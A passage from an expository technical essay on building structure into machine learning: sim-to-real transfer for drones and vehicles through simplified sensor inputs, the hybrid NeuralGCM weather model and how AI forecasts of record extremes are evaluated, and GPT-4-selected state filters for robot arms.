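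Exact symmetry also makes testing easier, because a network that is equivariant by construction has the same size of error on a molecule in every orientation, so one test covers them all. With augmentation, a good result in one orientation is only evidence about the others. Equivariance does not guarantee accuracy, and an equivariant network that gets a force wrong in one orientation will get it wrong in all of them.

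The symmetry must also hold for the whole problem. Falling objects do not behave the same way in every orientation, because gravity pulls them down. Brehmer and colleagues therefore gave the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. Without that input, an equivariant network given a single round ball at rest would have to predict that the ball stays where it is, however many falling balls it had been trained on. Rotating the ball about its centre leaves the input unchanged, so the predicted movement must also stay the same under every rotation, which is impossible if the ball moves in any direction.

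## Drones and model vehicles trained in simulation on simplified sensor input

Engineers can write down exactly how a molecule's coordinates change when it rotates, but they have no such formula for turning a simulated street into a photograph of a real one. Robots still do much of their learning in simulators because they crash thousands of times while learning, and simulated crashes cost nothing. A policy that works in the simulator often does worse on the real machine, a drop that researchers call the simulation-to-reality gap.

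Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from physics, since real motors and tyres respond differently from simulated ones. The rest comes from the sensors. If every kerb in a simulator has the same shade of grey, a network that learns to steer from the rendered images can find the edge of the road by looking for that shade, and nothing in its training penalises this. On a real road the shade changes with the weather, so the rule fails.

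In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) trained a network on simulated images to mark which pixels show road. The overlap between its marks and the correct ones was 97.5 per cent on simulated images and 56.7 per cent on real photographs.

Engineers can narrow the sensor gap with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator so that no single shade or texture is a reliable cue. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (Scaramuzza and Kaufmann, 2023) describes a drone-racing system that learned to find gates from unrealistic images with random lighting, gate shapes, floors and backgrounds. Engineers can instead convert simulated and real images into a simpler form in which the two look alike, and train the policy on that.

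### Road masks in, waypoints out

Müller and colleagues built a driving system with three parts. A perception network turns each camera image into a mask that labels every pixel "road" or "not road". The driving policy receives the mask and a command (left, straight or right at the next junction), and outputs the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A conventional controller then steers towards them. On the real vehicle, the steering command was 0.8 times the angle to the nearer waypoint.

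The mask removes texture, lighting and weather from the policy's input. The waypoints similarly keep vehicle-specific steering out of its output, because each waypoint is a place to reach rather than a wheel angle. A simulated car and a model truck can therefore use the same waypoint even though they steer differently.

The policy learned by imitating 28 hours of driving by a program that knew the simulated map and the car's exact position. The researchers trained the perception network on Cityscapes, a public set of real street photographs. It also worked well on simulated images, with an overlap of 92.2 per cent, compared with 87.4 per cent on their own real test photographs. They used this network in the simulator instead of the perfect road masks the simulator could have supplied, so the policy was exposed to realistic perception errors during training.

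To separate the effects of the two simplifications, the researchers trained four policies in one town in clear weather and compared them on 25 trips in each of four combinations of town and weather. The policy that went straight from images to steering and throttle drove fairly well in the training conditions, but its success rate fell to about a quarter in a new town, and it completed no trips after rain. Changing only its output to waypoints roughly doubled its success in the new town but did not help after rain. The policy that used masks but not waypoints completed some trips after rain but drove poorly overall. The policy with both masks and waypoints did best in all four combinations, and it outperformed an image policy trained in 12 other kinds of weather when both drove in the new weather.

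The researchers then put the policies on a truck one fifth of normal size, with no further training. In 11 short road-following trials, the best image policy succeeded in 27 per cent, which they think may have been partly luck. The policy with masks and waypoints succeeded in 82 per cent, and in 100 per cent when they also varied the colours and brightness of its training images. That version then drove three routes with a total of 23 turns. It missed four turns but made each on the second attempt, and it needed rescuing once, when it got stuck on a kerb.

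### An argument from distances between sensor readings

Two years later, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, gave a mathematical argument for why abstraction helps. Let J be the total cost of a flight, which grows as the drone strays from its planned path. In any state s, a real drone's sensors produce readings with some distribution M, and the simulated sensors produce readings with a distribution L. The argument has four steps:

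1. If two controllers choose similar actions, their flights cost about the same. An average difference of d between their actions changes the cost by at most C · d, for some constant C.
2. The network responds smoothly to its input. If two readings differ by d, the resulting actions differ by at most K · d, for some constant K.
3. The same network therefore acts as two slightly different controllers, π_r with real readings and π_s with simulated ones. Combining the first two steps gives J(π_r) − J(π_s) ≤ C · K · E[W(M, L)]. Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average difference that remains after pairing real readings with simulated ones in the best possible way, and E averages it over the states that the real drone visits.
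4. Now pass every reading through a function f before the network receives it, and choose f so that W(f(M), f(L)) ≤ W(M, L). The limit on the gap is then lower, or at least no higher.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on the abstract readings has a smaller gap than one trained on raw readings. The proof does not establish this, because step 4 compares only upper limits, and each actual gap can be far below its limit. The constants may also change with f. If f divides every reading by 1,000, W shrinks by a factor of 1,000, but the network must react 1,000 times as strongly to fly the same way, so K rises by the same factor and the limit does not change.

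The argument also covers only the difference between the two worlds, not how well the drone flies in either. If f replaced every image with a blank one, W would be zero, but the drone could not see. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore also require f to keep enough information for the task. Engineers use domain knowledge to judge whether it does, and only experiments can test that judgement.

### Tracked points for a drone doing loops

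For f, they chose feature tracking, a standard technique that finds distinctive points in an image, such as the corner of a window, and follows them from frame to frame. The policy received up to 40 points at a time, each described by five numbers: two for its position, two for its movement and one for how long the software had followed it. If the drone tilts, the window's corner moves across the image in the same way whether the wall is brick or white plaster.

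The policy also received the planned path and readings of the drone's own motion, and it output a total thrust and three rotation rates. It learned in simulation by imitating a controller that had access to the drone's exact state.

For comparison, the researchers trained a similar network on camera images. Both networks flew the Matty Flip, in which the drone turns to face backwards at speed and then flies a loop. The table shows results from ten simulated runs in each scene.

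| Visual input | Training scene: success | Training scene: average distance from planned path | Two scenes with new backgrounds: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 80% | 90 cm | 0% and 0% |
| Feature tracks | 100% | 53 cm | 100% and 100% |

The difference is large, but the researchers did not vary the scene's appearance during training, so the image network was not trained to ignore the background. Domain randomisation might have improved its results.

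With feature tracks, the real drone completed all ten attempts at each of three manoeuvres, at accelerations of up to 3g, without any training on real data. A version with only motion readings and no camera input completed 29 of the same 30 flights, so these flights give little evidence that vision helped. Vision mattered more over longer flights, where small errors in the motion readings add up. In a simulated sequence of six manoeuvres, adding vision raised the success rate from 85 to 95 per cent.

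### Learning through the simulator's equations

Much recent work changes how the policy learns from the simulator. Suppose a drone aims for a narrow gap and hits the frame 10 centimetres too low. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the resulting reward, so it varies the commands at random until some variation does better. A differentiable simulator also gives the derivative of each new state with respect to the previous state and command. The training program can then use the chain rule to calculate how much a little more thrust at each earlier moment would have raised the drone at the gap. Some weather models also learn through differentiable physical equations.

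*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Bianco, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a point that must pass through a slit. Learning through the equations succeeded with one simulated run per update. A basic method that used only rewards stayed at a success rate of about 10 to 12 per cent, even with 4,096 runs per update. Training drones to fly through a moving gap took about 45 times as long with PPO, the standard algorithm used in the Atari experiments, as with learning through the equations. That comparison is looser because the PPO agents had a differently tuned objective.

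This use of physics speeds up learning but doesn't make simulated images more realistic, so engineers still simplify what the policy sees. In *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives a depth image of only 32 by 24 pixels, each giving a distance. After 44 minutes of training on simulated rectangular gaps, the policy flew a real drone through an irregular hole, between tilted trees and through a partly blocked doorway. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses depth images, for avoiding obstacles.

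*Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces the drone's view further, to the outline of the gap in two black-and-white images. Each pixel is either on or off, so a tiny movement of the drone usually changes no pixels, and the derivative of the image is almost always zero. The researchers therefore send derivatives only through the physics. A second network, which receives the drone's full state during training, estimates the later consequences.

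Racing drones can also use simplified sensor input. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Separate software finds the racing gates in the camera image and estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation, and a small network turns these estimates into motor commands. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, presents a system with fewer hand-designed stages. It goes directly from a mask of the gates to motor commands and has reached 21 m/s.

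| Work | Visual input to the policy | Result on a real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Verraest and colleagues | 64 × 64 mask of the gates | 75 laps of small tracks without a crash |
| Bahnam and colleagues | None directly; an estimate of the drone's state | Two laps of the race track in 16.56 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 × 24 depth image | Flights through regular and irregular gaps |
| Gerdpratoom and colleagues | Outline of the gap from two viewpoints | Flights through gaps tilted by 45 to 80 degrees |
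| Bianco and colleagues | Corners of the gap, in up to four recent frames | 8 of 10 flights through a swinging gap |

None of these policies receives the colour image itself, so when several of the papers use the label "end-to-end", it means that one network handles everything after the simplification.

### Information that the policy never receives

A road mask contains no traffic lights, signs or lane markings, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. More driving practice would therefore not teach their policy to stop at a red light. They also trained it on streets without other cars or pedestrians. MonoRace detects only gates, and in a race with three other autonomous drones, it flew into one of them.

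Narrow abstractions also limit the tasks a policy can perform. Four corner points describe a rectangular gap well, but a hole with a ragged edge has no obvious corners. A depth image can show both, which helps explain how Zhang and colleagues' policy could handle shapes it had not trained on.

Simplified physics can discard something essential as well. An earlier policy, trained in the same kind of simulator to avoid obstacles, treated the drone as a point with no orientation. It never had to learn to tilt, and it passed through only 40 per cent of tilted openings in a wall. According to *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026), when a simulator leaves out variables, the remaining ones no longer fully determine what happens next, so correcting the simulator requires a history of earlier states. A single image has a similar limitation, because it shows where a gap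 is but not how it is moving. Bianco and colleagues' policy learned in fewer rounds of training when it received more past frames, although its final success rate hardly changed.

### Perception errors missing from training

Simplifying the sensor input moves part of the simulation-to-reality gap into the perception software. A policy trained on perfect masks or positions does not learn to handle errors in them.

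MonoRace was trained in simulation on simplified sensor input. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* (October 2026) quotes Guido de Croon, one of its developers, as saying that the training did not simulate vision. The researchers instead varied the simulated drone's physical properties, mostly by 40 per cent or more. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes poorly because the simulator left out errors in the estimated position.

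Zhang and colleagues compared their depth-image policy with one that received the gap's position and angle from an edge detector. With perfect depth images, their policy succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. With noisier depth images computed from two cameras, their policy's success rate fell slightly and the other's fell sharply. They conclude that the end-to-end design is inherently more robust. However, the other policy was trained on the gap's position and angle directly, so its training did not include the detector's errors. It was also trained with PPO. Müller and colleagues' truck shows that a policy with a separate perception stage can cope with imperfect perception if it is trained on that stage's real output.

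Engineers can also imitate the errors. Bianco and colleagues randomly shifted each corner by up to 10 pixels and sometimes hid corners. Verraest and colleagues trained a network on about 4,000 real and simulated masks to make the simulated ones look more like the real ones. Their policy then flew 25 laps with visibly poor masks. Consistent errors remained a problem. The perception network kept misidentifying one part of the test hall as a gate, and the researchers had to cover that part up.

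Some real flights show that a policy copes with real motors and air, but do not test whether it copes with a real camera. Gerdpratoom and colleagues computed the gap's outline from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone and the gap with external cameras, and they acknowledge that this leaves out perception flaws. Three of the four earlier end-to-end racing systems in Verraest and colleagues' comparison also used motion capture in this way.

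### Finding the faulty part

A readable interface should make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the truck leaves the road, an engineer can first check the mask. If the mask is right but the waypoints lie on the pavement, the fault is in the driving policy, and if the waypoints are also right, the fault is in the controller. Müller and colleagues list easier diagnosis as an advantage of their design but did not test it.

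MonoRace provides better evidence. Its developers could use the drone's estimated position and a map of the course to calculate where each gate should appear in the camera image, then compare this with where the perception network had found it. A mismatch pointed to an error in the estimate. They traced several crashes this way to the accelerometer, which could not measure more than 16g and gave wildly wrong readings in tight turns. They changed the software to replace those readings with predictions from a model of the drone. The controller that won the time trial had crashed in two of its first four flights, but completed all three after the change. Seven flights are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but replaying the recording of an earlier crash with the new software gave a path that correctly ended at the gate.

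The method works less well when the simplified sensor input is empty at the critical moment. Bianco and colleagues trained a policy to fly a drone through a gap, which leaves the camera's view just before the drone reaches it. For the last part of the flight, the policy relies on motion readings and recent commands. It succeeded in 99.3 per cent of runs in its training simulator, 81 per cent in a more realistic one and 8 of 10 on the real drone. In both real failures, the drone flew too low and hit the bottom edge of the gap. The researchers suspect a mismatch between simulated and real physics, but could not rule out perception errors or the starting position.

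Separate stages also have drawbacks. They add delay and pass errors from one stage to the next, as Scaramuzza and Kaufmann point out. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, a conventional system that first estimated the drone's position and then computed commands completed 70 per cent of the long acrobatic sequences, while the learned policy completed 95 per cent with the same sensors.

SkyDreamer's world model learns to decode the drone's position, speed and physical properties from its own internal values, which is meant to make them readable without a separate estimation stage. After a bad flight, the researchers can feed the recorded masks and commands to a revised model and see whether its position estimate improves, without flying again. The decoded position also determines when the system moves on to the next gate, and one flight ended early because a small position error prevented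 that switch. However, the motor commands come from the internal values, not the decoded position, so a correct position does not show why the drone turned.

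## Physical equations inside weather and climate models

A weather model can keep its physical equations after training and solve them again for every forecast, whereas a drone trained in a simulator stops using the simulator once training ends.

The traditional forecasting program, called a general circulation model, divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change from one moment to the next. But many important processes are smaller than a grid cell. A thundercloud, for example, may be only a few kilometres wide. Modellers therefore represent the combined effect of clouds, rain and radiation in a cell with approximate formulas, which they tune by hand to match past weather.

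Purely learned models contain no equations of motion. GraphCast, for example, is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses its own output as input to forecast further ahead. It learned from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics model. GraphCast's code has 5,417 lines, compared with 376,578 for one American physics model.

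Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, combined the two designs in a model called NeuralGCM.

| Design | Large-scale motion | Clouds, rain and radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model | Equations | Hand-tuned formulas |
| Purely learned model | Network | Network |
| NeuralGCM | Equations | Network |

### One step of NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM tracks seven quantities: two that describe the wind, the temperature, the surface pressure, and the amounts of water vapour, cloud ice and cloud droplets. Before the first step, a component called the encoder converts ERA5 data to the model's own vertical levels. Each step then has three parts:

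1. The solver calculates how fast large-scale motion is changing each quantity, given gravity and the Earth's rotation.
2. A neural network takes one vertical column of air at a time. It receives the column's values at every level, how steeply they vary horizontally, the incoming sunlight, and the temperature and ice cover of the sea below. It outputs how fast clouds, rain, radiation and small-scale turbulence are changing the column.
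3. The program adds the two rates together and moves the state forward.

Suppose the air in one cell is at 15 °C. The wind brings in colder air that cools the cell by 0.4 °C an hour, and the network estimates that condensing water warms it by 0.1 °C an hour. If both rates hold for half an hour, the temperature changes by (−0.4 + 0.1) × 0.5 = −0.15 °C, to 14.85 °C. In practice, the solver takes several shorter steps in that time and recalculates the cooling rate at each one. Running the network takes about one and a half times as much computation as a solver step, so the program usually reuses the network's estimate for the whole half hour.

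Under this division of labour, the network can change only the column it is given, so only the equations can move a storm from one place to another. The model applies the same network to every column on Earth, which builds in a symmetry like that of convolution.

### Training through the solver

In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately, on examples of how clouds and radiation affect a column of air, and then inserted it into a physics model. In that model, the network's output affects the weather it later receives as input. Small errors can therefore lead to conditions that were absent from its training data, and the simulation may drift or crash.

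Kochkov and colleagues instead trained the network inside the running model. Their solver is differentiable, like the drone simulators in the previous section, so they could compare a whole forecast with ERA5 and trace the error back through hundreds of steps to the network's weights. They began with six-hour forecasts and gradually extended them to as much as five days.

The longer forecasts expose errors that are negligible after a single step. Suppose the network makes a region 0.01 °C too warm every half hour. Unless something counteracts it, the error grows to 2.4 °C after five days, or 240 steps, which is large enough for training to push the network strongly towards correcting it.

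NeuralGCM's one- to ten-day forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best learned models. Kochkov and colleagues also tested it on years increasingly far beyond its training data. GraphCast's errors tended to grow with the gap between training and test years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend over five years.

The versions for climate simulation were trained on forecasts of at most three days, yet many of their simulations could run for decades. Of 37 two-year simulations, 35 finished without becoming unstable. With a coarser version, 22 of 37 forty-year simulations finished, and these tracked the observed warming trend well. The researchers analysed only those 22, so the good match leaves out the 15 runs that did not finish.

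### Warmer seas

NeuralGCM simulates the atmosphere and takes sea temperature as an input. This makes it easy to test outside its training conditions by warming the sea by the same amount everywhere. In most regions, natural year-to-year variation in sea temperature rarely exceeds 2 kelvin, so the training data contain few or no examples of greater warming.

Earlier hybrids had struggled with this kind of test. In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks for each of four designs on a simulated ocean-covered planet, then ran them in a version with seas 4 kelvin warmer. In the basic design, which described moisture as the mass of vapour in the air, only 4.5 per cent of the simulations lasted a full year. Replacing this with relative humidity raised the share to 13 per cent. Warm air can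 hold more vapour, so the mass of vapour goes beyond its training range in a warmer climate, but relative humidity mostly stays between 0 and 100 per cent. Adding inputs such as ozone and the angle of the sun raised the share to 23 per cent, so most simulations still failed.

When Kochkov and colleagues warmed the sea by 1 or 2 kelvin in NeuralGCM, the model reproduced some of the changes that climate scientists expect. At 4 kelvin, its response differed from those expectations. The researchers also report that simulations with warmed seas drifted over time.

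In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), Chen, Leung and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version and many more runs. They compared the newer version with seven physics models whose seas were 4 kelvin warmer. The table gives global averages per kelvin of sea warming.

| Model | Sea warming | Warming of air near the surface | Increase in rain and snow |
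|---|---|---|---|
| Physics models | +4 K | 1.05 K | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 36-year runs | +2 K | 0.97 K | 4.2% |
| | +4 K | 0.75 K | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, one-year runs | +1 K | 1.01 K | 3.8% |
| | +2 K | 0.94 K | 3.8% |
| | +3 K | 0.89 K | 3.8% |
| | +4 K | 0.89 K | 3.7% |

Chen and colleagues call these averages broadly consistent with the physics models. That description is fair at +2 kelvin but overstates the agreement at +4 kelvin, where the air in the long runs warmed by 3.0 kelvin instead of 4.2. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land responds.

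NeuralGCM's larger failures were in the circulation and higher in the atmosphere. In the physics models, both jet streams, the bands of strong westerly wind in the middle latitudes, moved towards the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude per kelvin. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet did not move significantly, and the southern jet moved 0.64 degrees per kelvin towards the equator. NeuralGCM also cooled the bottom of the tropical stratosphere far too much.

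Chen and colleagues trace the excess cooling partly to missing inputs. In recent decades the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of carbon dioxide and ozone. NeuralGCM receives neither as input, so the researchers think it learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. If so, this is a shortcut like the one in Pong, and raising only the sea temperature exposed it. Training also checked the model's output at only four stratospheric levels, although 11 of its 37 levels lie at that height.

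The same study tested NeuralGCM on more familiar weather. The model predicted winter storms over the North Pacific well for two days but made them at least 50 per cent too strong and too large by the third. Relative to natural variation, its average error in forecasting these storms was 0.45 in years before its training data began and 0.38 over a longer period that included the training years. It also reproduced the worldwide effects of El Niño about as well as physics models do, though it exaggerated the differences between these effects and those of La Niña.

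Chen and colleagues attribute the model's successes in the warmer climate to the solver. This is plausible, because the equations of motion don't change as the sea warms, while the network learned its rules for clouds from the present climate. But they did not test a version without the solver, and the physics models are an imperfect standard for comparison, since nobody has observed a world 4 kelvin warmer.

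### Do learned models have a ceiling?

Record-breaking weather also lies beyond past experience, at least locally, and forecasters can check the outcome within days. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell in each calendar month. They collected every value from 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with a single heatwave contributing many.

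Learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, a limit that physical equations don't have.

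This would be strong evidence for building in physics if the test were fair to both kinds of model. The main objection is that the test selects cases by their outcome. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and each of ten days has a 90 per cent chance of reaching 36 °C and a 10 per cent chance of reaching 42 °C. The temperature breaks the record on one of the ten days. A careful forecaster predicts the average, 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 42 = 36.6 °C, every day. An alarmist predicts 42 °C every day.

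| Forecaster | Prediction | Mean squared error, all ten days | Squared error, record day only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 36.6 °C | 3.24 | 29.16 |
| Alarmist | 42 °C | 32.4 | 0 |

The alarmist scores ten times worse overall but perfectly on the day of the catastrophe. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that evaluates its sales forecast only when the strawberries have sold out by midday.

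The errors in the example also grow with the margin. If the rare hot day reaches 44 °C instead of 42 °C, the average rises only to 36.8 °C, and the careful forecaster is 7.2 degrees too low instead of 5.4. At 46 °C the error is 9 degrees. These errors occur even though the forecaster knows the exact probabilities and has no cap on its forecasts. Training on squared error pushes learned models toward the same kind of average, so the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found is not by itself evidence of a cap.

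To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues ran further tests that took false alarms into account, and HRES did better in those too. The example explains why a good forecaster underpredicts records, but not why HRES underpredicted them less. Either HRES had better information about the coming weather, or its forecasts were more extreme than its information justified.

### Counting the false alarms

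In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by applying several scores to the same forecasts for 2022. HRES again generally came first when they scored only the record days, but it did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times when the score also counted false alarms. The next table shows part of the reason.

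| Record | Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that did not happen | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES catches more records partly because it predicts more of them. The learned models miss most records, so anyone who takes their single forecast literally will get few warnings. If the record is 40 °C, the score that favours the learned models penalises a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C three times as heavily as a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C. A service that issues heat warnings might want the missed record to be penalised more heavily than the false alarm.

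Biegert and colleagues then separated how much information the forecasts contained from how well they were calibrated. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about records, and calibration accounted for most of the difference in scores. In an earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them, and found that those from GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. These results suggest that HRES did better on record days mainly because its forecasts were more extreme, and only slightly, if at all, because they contained more information.

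With an ensemble, a forecaster does not have to choose between an average and an extreme. An ensemble consists of many forecasts of the same day, and if 5 out of 50 exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 10 per cent. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. The score is averaged over all days, and lower is better. On the ten days above, a forecaster who always gives 10 per cent scores 0.09, and one who always gives 100 per cent scores 0.9.

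Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, used scores of this kind to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble for 2022. On a score that covers both the probability and the size of a record, all four were better for heat and cold at every lead time tested. Two days ahead, they improved on the physics ensemble by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. For wind, three of the four were better, but two of these lost their lead at long range with a threshold well above the old record. The fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, was 29 per cent worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead.

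The learned ensembles' advantage on heat grew as the researchers raised the threshold, the opposite of what one would expect from a ceiling. But only 28 cases in the year passed the highest threshold, and the physics ensemble predicted such cases about eight times too often. Much of the gain came from days when no record was broken. Such days accounted for about 99 per cent of the improvement on heat records two days ahead for WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles. WeatherNext 2 raised fewer false alarms but was hardly better on days when a record was broken.

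The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts, three of the four learned ensembles generally did worse than the physics ensemble at the heat record, though they tended to do better than it at higher thresholds. The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these measurements, two learned ensembles also beat the physics ensemble on heat records, by 7 to 19 per cent at about three days ahead. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

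### What the rankings can show about built-in physics

For temperature, these results show that a forecasting model can be useful beyond local records without solving physical equations. They do not measure how much the equations help, because the systems differ in too many other ways. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, while HRES was not trained on any score. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, two or three years later than the other learned ensembles. Models that start from ERA5 can benefit from observations made up to nine hours after the forecast begins, compared with three hours for HRES. None of these forecasting studies ran a controlled test that changed only the equations and kept the data, training loss, starting conditions and resolution the same, much as the studies of symmetry did for colliding objects and molecules.

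Even purely learned models depend on physics. A physics model helped produce their training data, and most of them still need one to prepare the starting state.

The best direct evidence on how well hybrid models forecast records is a small comparison in the appendix of Wessel and colleagues' paper. The comparison used the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up because NeuralGCM does not forecast the temperature near the ground. NeuralGCM did better than the physics ensemble at most thresholds, but for records the difference was not statistically significant.

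Predicting a local record is also a mild test of extrapolation. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London before 2022 but is ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model is trained on data from both places. But the training data contain no example of seas that are 4 kelvin warmer everywhere. Predicting records well therefore does not show that a purely learned model could simulate a much warmer climate, and NeuralGCM's problems at +4 kelvin show that including the equations of motion does not guarantee that a model can.

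### Checking water, wind and mass

NeuralGCM's structure makes its water budget easier to check. Only the solver moves water sideways, so any other change in a column's water must come from the network. If the network removes 5 millimetres of water from a column in a day, rainfall exceeded evaporation by 5 millimetres. In a purely learned model, one network produces the total change, which can't be divided in this way. Kochkov and colleagues used this separation to compare NeuralGCM's water budget with ERA5's, and found that it matched well outside the tropics but underestimated tropical extremes. The check can't distinguish 5 millimetres of rain with no evaporation from 8 millimetres of rain with 3 of evaporation.

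Other checks need only the finished forecast, so they work for any model, with or without built-in equations. One uses the fact that large-scale winds away from the equator result from a near-balance between pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation. GraphCast's forecasts departed further from the correct balance as they extended further into the future. NeuralGCM's built-in equations helped it stay closer to that balance, and HRES was slightly closer still.

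Conserved quantities are harder to handle because the network can add or remove any amount of water, even if the solver neither creates nor destroys it. Their combined output then contains the network's errors. Kochkov and colleagues list obeying physical constraints among the unsolved problems. Lin and colleagues could not enforce conservation in their hybrid models without additional inputs and outputs. Their networks predicted how fast the air gained heat and moisture, but not how much rain fell, which is needed to balance the water budget.

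Engineers can sometimes enforce conservation from outside the model. Average global surface pressure measures the total weight of the air, which should hardly change. Chen and colleagues held this pressure fixed in all their NeuralGCM simulations to keep the model stable. This fixes the total weight of the air but not its distribution, and the southern jet stream still moved in the wrong direction.

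## State filters and simulators written by language models

Physicists worked out the equations in NeuralGCM, and people who could solve Blocks World wrote the rules for it. Language models are trained on text about many tasks, so researchers now use them to write state abstractions and simulators that used to require an expert.

### Letting GPT-4 choose what a robot sees

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used a language model to filter the input of a simulated robot arm. The objects on the arm's table come in 29 types and 81 colours or textures, which makes 2,349 combinations, and the arm learns by imitating at most 50 demonstrations. Suppose the user asks for "something to drink water out of". The method has four steps:

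1. Software lists the objects on the table in words, such as a wooden bowl and a red heart.
2. A program asks GPT-4 about every object type and every colour in turn: could the target have it? Ideally GPT-4 answers yes to "bowl", "pan" and "container", and yes to every colour.
3. The program replaces the camera image with a mask that marks only the matching objects.
4. A neural network learns to move the arm from the mask alone.

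The policy's input never includes the heart, so the policy cannot learn to rely on it. The input also leaves out the command, because the mask already marks the target.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives on 13 tasks. In one, 18 people chose the relevant features by hand from the same lists. In the other, the policy received the whole image and the command, and one version also received the outlines of all objects. Policies with filtered input succeeded more often than those without at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. GPT-4's filters worked about as well as the hand-made ones and took users much less time. Policies with filtered input also performed better when the researchers changed the target's colour or added a distracting object.

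In these tests the simulator supplied perfect names and outlines for the objects. The researchers also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After one demonstration of each task, Spot had to fetch fruit and throw away drinks, and it usually succeeded. Most failures happened because the vision software detected an object but could not describe it properly, and GPT-4 can only select objects from the description it receives.

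### When the filter drops something that matters

GPT-4's choices were sometimes inconsistent. For "a consonant with a warm color on it", it accepted dark red and green stripes but rejected red and green stripes. The mask would therefore omit a letter R with the rejected pattern, leaving the policy with no object to reach for. The researchers made a similar mistake by leaving the letter T out of their own list of correct answers for this task.

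A filter can also fail because the command is incomplete. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to throw away a can but doesn't mention wanting it to keep away from electronics, so the filter keeps the can and removes a laptop. Suppose the user demonstrates a straight path when the table is clear, and a path 40 centimetres to the left when the laptop is in the way. After filtering, the two scenes look the same. Training minimises the squared error, so the policy learns the average, a path 20 centimetres to the left, which may hit the laptop.

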